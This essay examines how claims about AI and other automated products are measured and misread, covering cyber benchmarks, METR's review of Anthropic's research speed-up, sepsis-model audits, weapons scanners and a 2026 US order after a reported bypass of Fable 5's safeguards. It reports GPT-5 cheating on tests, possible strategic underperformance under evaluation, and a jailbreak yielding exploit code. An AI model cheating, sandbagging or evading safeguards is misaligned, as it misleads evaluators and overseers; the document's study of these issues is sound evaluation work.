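The harder group of tasks required crashing a program by corrupting its memory. GPT-4 Turbo's score on these rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts. Part of the increase came from better detection of memory errors. With Meta's prompt, a single attempt and no new tools for the model, adding software that catches these errors more reliably doubled the score to 0.32.

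Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the programs contained an unintended, much easier way to crash them. When they removed it and reran the tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55. Meta's figure had understated what the model could do on these tasks, and the first Naptime figure had overstated it.

Even after getting far higher scores, Glazunov and Brand thought such tools would have to improve substantially before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. Each test program was certain to contain a flaw, and it was always clear how the model's input would reach the program. In a large piece of real software, much of the work is deciding where to look. So although the new scores showed that Meta's test had missed an ability, the models might still be unable to do a security researcher's job.

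That judgement is now out of date. Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* compares two tools that Google regularly uses to find vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Over six months, BigSleep, which uses language models, found 45 vulnerabilities, while Fuzzilli, which feeds V8 large numbers of generated programs, found 37. The measured overlap between their findings was 25%, and further experiments put it at about 60%. On either figure, only language models could find a substantial share of the flaws. This comparison on real software is better evidence of marginal capability than any score on the small test programs.

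The amount of help a tester gives also matters when trying to reproduce another model's discovery. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a smaller model could have found a vulnerability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly found. Success shows that the smaller model can search for flaws and recognise one if it was given the entire codebase and no hints, but if it was given only the faulty function and told that something is wrong there, success shows that it can explain a flaw somebody else has found. The tester should also try the repaired code, because a model that calls every function dangerous will appear to find the vulnerability every time.

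A buyer who reads that a cheap model reproduced the discovery, but not that it was shown only the faulty function, may overestimate what the model can do. Dismissing the model because it fails with the whole codebase would be just as wrong, since an attacker could write a simple program that feeds it one function at a time. The model's usefulness would then depend on how many false alarms someone has to sort through.

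Elicitation is harder still because models may perform differently when they detect a test. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes one check, in which an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and helped METR judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The review also caught GPT-5 cheating many times. Undetected cheating could make a model look more capable than it is, so testers need to look for cheating as well as underperformance.

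### One experiment and two conclusions

Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions from the same results. After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tested whether the model could help people design biological weapons. The company divided the work into five stages, from coming up with an idea to releasing the agent, and tested experts and students. According to Chan, experts did better with GPT-4 at all five stages and students did better at three, but OpenAI reported that the effect wasn't statistically significant.

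OpenAI had treated the stages as five separate tests and demanded stronger evidence for each one. This is a standard precaution, because five independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm have about a 23% chance of producing at least one. Chan argues that it was the wrong precaution here because the stages were parts of a single task, and that the improvements, when added together, were statistically significant for people who already had some expertise.

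Chan has a good point about the structure of the task, although researchers should ideally choose how to combine results before they see them. A legislator who took OpenAI's finding as proof that GPT-4 gave no help would have concluded more than the evidence supported, because a strict test can easily miss a moderate effect. Chan's version can also mislead readers who take "significant" to mean "large".

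### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

A 2026 dispute concerns how much AI is speeding up AI development. In August, Anthropic published a risk report on its models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's public position was that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

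METR read a private version of the report that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

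The public wording wasn't false, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left readers with too low an impression of the speed-up. They had no way of knowing that the estimate was so close to two, or that Anthropic thought the speed-up might have passed two. That number matters because Anthropic's safety policy also uses it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase plausibly be due to AI.

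In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had also objected to an earlier risk report, published in February. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from surveys of this kind. METR's trial with programmers is a good reason for such caution, because they thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and gave a far lower estimate of how much faster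 the models were improving.

For that estimate, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate varied considerably with the method, much as GPT-4's percentile had. The main analysis, which used an index combining many benchmarks, gave 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, before METR added recent unreleased models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

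METR's factor of two is easily confused with the one in the August report. METR compared the current rate of progress with an earlier rate, while Anthropic compared research with AI to research without it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). This calculation is rough and the figures are uncertain, but it means that METR's "twice as fast" doesn't by itself contradict what Anthropic told the public in August. Anthropic's private text is stronger evidence against the public wording.

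Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary omits that the finding applies only to well-specified tasks. METR's evidence is strongest for work with clear answers, and nobody yet knows how far the improvement extends to open-ended work.

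Anthropic responded mostly to METR's broader assessment rather than to the wording of the August report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, interpreted its results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

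Other researchers can't settle the matter by repeating the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers move faster. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models.

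## Audits and legal cases about products in use

A hospital that buys a prediction tool can compare the tool's warnings with what happened to its own patients. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this for a widely used sepsis tool and reported in 2021 that it was much less accurate than its developer had said. Schools, writers and car buyers have also paid for AI products based on claims they couldn't easily check, and journalists or regulators had to challenge those claims.

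These records mostly concern what sellers claimed and contain less direct evidence of what buyers believed. Purchases are indirect evidence, since a school board that spends millions on weapons scanners presumably expects them to detect weapons.

### A sepsis alarm at one hospital

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognise sepsis as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical-records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when it is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Epic had built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction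 Model*.

Epic reported that its sepsis model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model would get 1, and tossing a coin would get 0.5. The AUC doesn't measure how many cases the model finds or how many of its alerts are right, because those also depend on the score that triggers an alert.

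The Michigan team validated the product externally, meaning that people other than its maker tested it on data the maker didn't choose. They used 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and disregarded alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. The AUC was 0.63. With the alarm set to go off at a score of 6, the rounded results per 1,000 hospital stays were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
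|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 22 | 159 |
| Model raised no alert | 44 | 774 |

The model therefore missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. A hospital could catch more cases by lowering the alarm threshold, but would get even more false alarms.

The table also makes the model look more useful than it was. Most of the 22 patients it correctly flagged got antibiotics promptly, so for them the alert may have added nothing. In every 1,000 stays, the model flagged only about five sepsis patients whom doctors hadn't treated promptly. That is the best available estimate of what the model could add to existing care at Michigan, and it means the model flagged 38 patients for each one the alert might have helped.

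### Two definitions of sepsis

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh said that Epic had, in effect, trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

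A later Michigan study showed how much the timing matters. It covered 77,000 adult patients, and University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives three results for the same model:

- 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay
- 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis
- 53% when they counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test that doctors order when they suspect a serious infection

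The researchers suspected that the model was partly detecting the doctors' own suspicions. A hospital manager would have thought the model excellent from the first figure alone, but worthless as an early warning from the last alone. The university's press release is also easy to misread, because it describes 87% as how often the model could "correctly identify a high-risk patient". The figure is the share of comparisons between two patients that the model got right, not the share of sepsis patients it found.

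Michigan's result does not hold everywhere, either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the original model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Quoting 0.63 as the model's accuracy in every hospital will overstate it in some and understate it in others.

The hospitals that relied on Epic's figure could have checked it themselves. Michigan's software had already stored the scores, so the researchers in the later study only had to retrieve them and compare them with the patients' records. But hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, and the original model had been on sale for about three years before the Michigan results came out.

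### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022. The original used a fairly simple formula and included antibiotic orders among its predictors, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had started treatment. The new version combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 in its own tests at three sites.

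*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version of Epic's model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Singh and Andrew Wong had both worked on the critical 2021 study, so the team had no record of favoring Epic. The AUCs were 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Epic's figures were about right for the first two and too low for the others. The new version beat the old one at every site. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

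A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the alarm level at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. At Michigan, their results imply about 25 cases caught, 16 missed and 160 false alarms for every 1,000 visits. At MetroHealth, where sepsis was less common and the model worked better, they imply about 11 caught, seven missed and 40 false alarms. A buyer in Michigan who relied on MetroHealth's results would expect only a quarter of the false alarms that Michigan's own results imply.

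These figures also leave out some patients. The new version is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as missed, the share the model caught falls from 60% to about 42%.

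Other features of the study could have made the model look better than it would in a typical hospital. All four sites had adjusted it to their own patients, so the results don't apply to a hospital that installs it without adjusting it. Staff were also seeing its alerts, which may have prompted them to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes this less of a worry. They didn't test whether the model saves lives.

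Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. A reviewer assessing a hospital's use of "the Epic sepsis model" therefore has to ask which version it uses. The 2021 study is good evidence against buying the original without a local test, but citing it against the new version understates what that version can do.

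### Weapons scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners. It says they use AI to tell weapons from items such as keys and laptops, so people don't have to empty their pockets. In 2021 its chief executive said Evolv had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives".

In March 2022 the school board in Utica, New York, spent $3.7 million on Evolv's scanners for 13 schools. On 31 October a student carried a large knife through the scanners at Proctor High School and stabbed another student several times. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* quotes the superintendent, Brian Nolan, as saying that everyone who watched the video asked how the knife had got into the school. This is unusually direct evidence that the buyer expected the scanners to detect knives. The district's investigation concluded that the system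 "was not designed to detect knives". The district replaced Proctor's scanners with ten metal detectors, but Nolan said in 2023 that it couldn't afford to do the same at the other 12 schools.

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, based at the University of Southern Mississippi, had already found the weakness when it tested Evolv's scanner at an Ohio stadium in 2021. Its public report gave Evolv 2.84 out of 3. A longer private report gave 1.3 out of 3 for large knives, because the scanner had missed them in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. With so few attempts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths. The 42% is also an average across different kinds of knife, and the scanner apparently missed certain kinds every time, which matters more to a school.

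IPVM, a security-equipment research company, obtained the private report through a public-records request. NBC 5 Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that IPVM received it by mistake and published it in autumn 2022, months after Utica had bought the scanners. IPVM also obtained emails and drafts. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* describes a draft in which an Evolv employee had deleted the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". The centre said it had used tracked changes to collect feedback and hadn't let Evolv edit the report directly.

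The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, brought a case against Evolv in November 2024, alleging that the company had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The agency also objected to Evolv describing the stadium test as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv hadn't disclosed that it helped design the test and worked with the centre to remove unfavourable results.

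This made the problem harder for buyers to discover than in the sepsis case. A school board member who looked for an external validation would have found one, with a high score and a university centre's name on it. To find the problem, they would have had to ask who designed the test, whether there was a fuller version, and how the scanner performed on knives alone.

They would also have needed the false-alarm rate at the same setting. After the stabbing, school officials made the scanners more sensitive, which led to what the FTC called a "50% false alarm rate". That could mean that half of the alarms were false or that half of all scans set off a false alarm. The scanner has the same trade-off as the sepsis model, so it might find weapons at one setting and let people walk through without stopping at another, but not do both at the same setting.

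According to the digital-rights group EFF, a trial of a weapons scanner in the New York subway produced 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, or about 4%, and police recovered 12 knives and no guns. But nobody searched everyone who passed without an alarm, so the trial can't show how many weapons the scanner missed.

Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The order bars it from making misleading claims about its scanners' performance, and Evolv had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. In April 2026, Evolv agreed to pay $15 million to shareholders who said it had misled them, Bloomberg Law reported in *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026).

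In the stadium test, the scanners detected many types of gun every time, although they missed two very small handguns. In *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, a Utah school district told KSL that its scanners had been an "effective deterrent" and that students were bringing fewer weapons to school. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the scanners detect weapons, because a student who believes that a scanner catches every knife may leave a knife at home even if the scanner would have missed it.

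### A detector for AI-written text

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy to marketers, students and other writers, and for about a year it charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traces that figure to tests by students in Norway, who had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. It scored 98.3% on academic text, but its best accuracy on other text was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the non-academic AI-written text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain writing, but the company never tested the tool on such text, or on text from the other AI models it named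 in its advertising.

This broad claim was based on a narrow test and left out the worse results. The students had published those along with the better ones, but a customer had little chance of finding them without knowing which model Workado was using.

The FTC then understated the tool's accuracy. When it announced the case, it said the tool was just 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and a senior official said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". The 53% covers only AI-written text. The complaint gives the best overall accuracy as 74.5%, and the agency's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes the 53% correctly.

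The difference matters to a student whose teacher uses the tool. Suppose that both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, which the complaint doesn't specify. If *h* is the share of human texts that the tool labelled correctly, then

(53.2% + *h*) ÷ 2 = 74.5%,

which makes *h* about 96%. Out of 100 AI texts and 100 human texts, the tool would flag 53 of the first and four of the second, while a coin would flag about 50 of each. So the tool was poor at catching AI text but, on this assumption, rarely accused a human writer. The FTC was still right that the results didn't support a claim of 98%. But its announcement is a rare example of a regulator publicly describing what an AI system can do when its own documents allow a check, and the announcement understated the system's accuracy.

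The FTC approved the final order with Workado on 28 August 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025). Workado may advertise the accuracy of its detection products only if it has reliable evidence and publishes a description of that evidence. The case ended in a settlement, like Evolv's, so no court ruled on the allegations.

### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

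In its case against Tesla, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for features that help a driver who must still supervise the car. It also objected to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The agency said in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that the cars couldn't operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla published those words, and still couldn't.

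Car buyers relied on Tesla's names for its driving systems, and a test drive wouldn't have protected them. A system that needs the driver to intervene once in a thousand miles will probably seem flawless on a ten-mile drive. Buyers would have needed figures from someone other than Tesla on how often drivers had to intervene.

Tesla had used the names in public for years, so the case did not depend on uncovering anything hidden. In its defence, Tesla argued that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

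After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the names misleading. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the ruling placed Tesla's naming in "a long but unlawful tradition" of companies using deliberate ambiguity to mislead customers. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings in December but put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the sales suspension. Tesla had already changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the DMV announced in February 2026 that it would not suspend the licences.

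Tesla is still contesting the decision. It sued the DMV in February, alleging that the agency had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in a separate case that Tesla customers in California couldn't sue as a class over its self-driving claims. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court ruled this way because there was no proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The court was deciding whether the customers could sue together, so a reporter would be wrong to present the ruling as a finding that Tesla's claims were true.

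Readers can just as easily conclude too much from the DMV's decision. Unless a court overturns it, the decision establishes that the names overstated what the cars could do. It doesn't measure how well the system drives under supervision, and a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis would learn almost nothing from it about accident rates.

### Which errors leave a record

These four products can't show what share of sellers' claims are false or how often buyers believe them, because regulators and researchers didn't choose the products at random. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, so its cases leave out scanners that do what their makers promise. Michigan's researchers had a better reason for picking the sepsis model, since hundreds of hospitals were using it, but one widely used model can't represent all hospital software.

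The legal records are even less useful for finding understatements. Advertising law punishes companies for promising too much, but nobody prosecutes a company for claiming too little or a buyer for being too sceptical. The understatements in this section came up only by accident, when Wong and colleagues got better results at two sites than Epic had claimed, and when the FTC's announcement didn't match its own complaint. If a hospital read about the 2021 study, turned down the updated sepsis model and then missed a case the model would have caught, there would be no alert in the patient's file and probably no complaint to investigate.

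## The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Regulators took years to act on Evolv's and Tesla's claims about their products. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's AI models three days after their release, then lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Researchers had reported a way to bypass the safeguards on the public model. Officials believed the bypass exposed a dangerous ability, while Anthropic said it gave people nothing they couldn't get from weaker models.

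The case is more direct evidence about regulators than any survey, because officials were judging a particular product on a particular date. But most of the technical findings are secret, and much of what the public knows about them comes from Anthropic.

### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. SC Media reported that Project Glasswing had about 200 members, who already had Mythos Preview, an earlier version.

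Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block potentially harmful security work. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Security workers joked on launch day that they couldn't get the model to do basic defensive tasks, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

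It was therefore easy to confuse what the underlying model could do, what Fable 5 would do for a member of the public, and what someone gained by getting past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Someone who got past a safeguard might still get only routine help.

Anthropic says Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Prospect discussed the episode in terms of "criti-hype", which here would mean criticism that starts by accepting the company's own claims. Those claims probably made any report of a bypass more alarming, since anyone who believed them would assume that only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's full capabilities. But there was some evidence for the claims. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* (2026)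 reports that Mythos had already found 271 bugs in one version of the Firefox browser and a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

### Two warnings on 11 June

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a banking committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. He said General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, had told him this. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of advanced models before release.

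On the same day, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a separate concern. He warned that people could jailbreak (bypass the safeguards of) Anthropic's most powerful models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon researchers had reported a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it had reasons not to exaggerate the problem, although it also competes with Anthropic in AI.

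*Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that White House officials asked the NSA for help, and the agency replied that it believed someone could strip away Fable 5's guardrails. That judgement left open whether a person who got past the guardrails would gain much that other models didn't already offer.

Several tense calls followed on 12 June. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic told the White House that the bypass was relatively simple and that people could easily do the same with other available models. Officials replied that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Politico, as quoted by IAPP, reported that they were "unmoved" by the arguments of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and felt that Amazon's findings gave them "proof".

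Both positions could be right. Code that exploits a flaw can be dangerous even if many models can write it, but withdrawing one of those models then does little to stop an attacker. The officials' case for restricting Fable 5 alone therefore depended on whether it could do things other models could not, and they published no evidence about that.

### The order and the two accounts of it

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get the government's approval before letting any foreign national, including foreign employees of its own, use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. The United States had never applied export controls directly to an AI model.

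Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Reuters saw a copy, and Freifeld reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The two accounts are compatible, because a letter can name a risk without giving evidence for it.

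David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on 13 June, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" when he refused. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was plainly serious, and he pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as one.

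Sacks said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside the government, so his account is second-hand. His argument also depends on the premise that the bypass let people operate the cyberweapon. Getting past one safeguard might give access to all of Mythos's abilities or only a few, and Amazon's report apparently contained examples of fairly modest ones.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its testers, who included the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic had also warned at launch that probably no company could make a model completely resistant to bypasses.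 It argued that developers could release almost no models if one narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall.

The 12 June statement did not mention, however, that Fable 5 had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, in addition to identifying vulnerabilities. Anthropic acknowledged this in its later post. A reader who relied on the first statement would have underestimated what Amazon's researchers got from the model. Neither of Anthropic's accounts addresses the allegation that Amodei refused to act.

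### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic published its own comparison of models on 30 June. It said that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also said that eight models it had tested could all produce the exploit demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7.

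If Anthropic is right, the examples in Amazon's report gave the user almost no additional capability. The inclusion of Kimi is especially awkward for the government's case because Moonshot, its Chinese developer, has released it as an open model. Lutnick therefore could not have kept this ability from Chinese military intelligence by restricting Fable 5.

But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and its post doesn't give the prompts, the number of attempts or the amount of help each model received. A tester who shows a small model where to look has done part of the work for it, as with attempts to reproduce Mythos Preview's discoveries.

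The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers reported, and someone else might have used the same bypass to ask for something worse. Anthropic responds that bypasses vary in how much they unlock. The mildest kind gets an answer that is probably harmless but that the classifiers block as a precaution. A more serious kind unlocks one harmful behaviour, and a universal bypass unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic put Amazon's finding in the mildest group and said it exposed no ability unique to Mythos. This classification is reasonable, but the company published no figures on how this bypass performed on more dangerous requests.

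Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, called the order "a misread of the research paper" in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Anthropic had given her a copy of the research. She said the researchers had tested known vulnerabilities and others they had planted in their own code, and that the paper discussed no new flaws in real code.

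Moussouris has advised the US government on export controls, so she knows both the technology and the law. But Anthropic chose to show her the paper, and she interpreted it without repeating the experiment. According to CyberScoop's account of what she wrote, the research covered Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model, so the unpublished paper may already contain a comparison that Anthropic didn't run.

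Her description leaves some uncertainty about Fable 5's ability. The known vulnerabilities may have been in its training data, as published test questions can be. But the absence of new vulnerabilities from the paper doesn't show that Fable 5 can't find any, because the researchers apparently weren't looking for them.

Other security specialists agreed with Moussouris. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, published an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. More than 40 people, including Moussouris, had signed by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). SC Media later counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security.

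The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said people could reproduce the reported results with GPT-5.5, older Claude models or Kimi, and that the bypass enabled only ordinary security review of code. They believed the order took the best tools away from defenders while attackers would keep theirs. They wanted the government to base any restrictions on scientific evidence and enforce them openly.

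Many of the signatories regularly use other models for security audits, so their opinion deserves weight. But neither Axios nor SC Media mentions any test results in the letter, and Anthropic had made much the same argument about GPT-5.5 two days earlier.

The signatories' claim about Mythos is harder to accept than their claim about Fable 5. Anthropic says no other model matches Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Stamos himself told Axios that Fable 5 could write a demonstration of a flaw, but only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. Zack Korman, co-founder of the security company Embroidery, said the letter's statements "contradict each other". Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. The signatories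 make a good case that Fable 5's reported outputs were ordinary, but reviewers shouldn't conclude from this that the underlying model is ordinary too.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI doesn't appear to have published this conclusion. Even if Anthropic reported it accurately, the conclusion is about how well the safeguards work, so it doesn't confirm the comparison with other models. It is also compatible with the NSA's view, since a safeguard can block almost everything and still have a hole.

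On 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the missing information: whether the capability of concern was unique to one model, whether the department had evaluated other models by the same standard, and which technical evaluations it had relied on. They asked for a reply by 26 June, but the department doesn't appear to have published one. Their letter shows that legislators can identify the right comparison without being able to test a model themselves, though they had to depend on the department to provide it.

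### How Warner's remark spread

The Economist quoted Warner accurately on 14 June, in an article by Shashank Joshi. About a week later the quotation went viral, and some social media users turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

News sites also made the claim sound more certain. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* did state that no government agency had confirmed it. The headline of Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* did not mention that a senator was repeating what a general had told him. On 21 June the news app Inshorts published Mishra's *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours* (2026), which dropped the word "almost" from the headline but kept it in the text.

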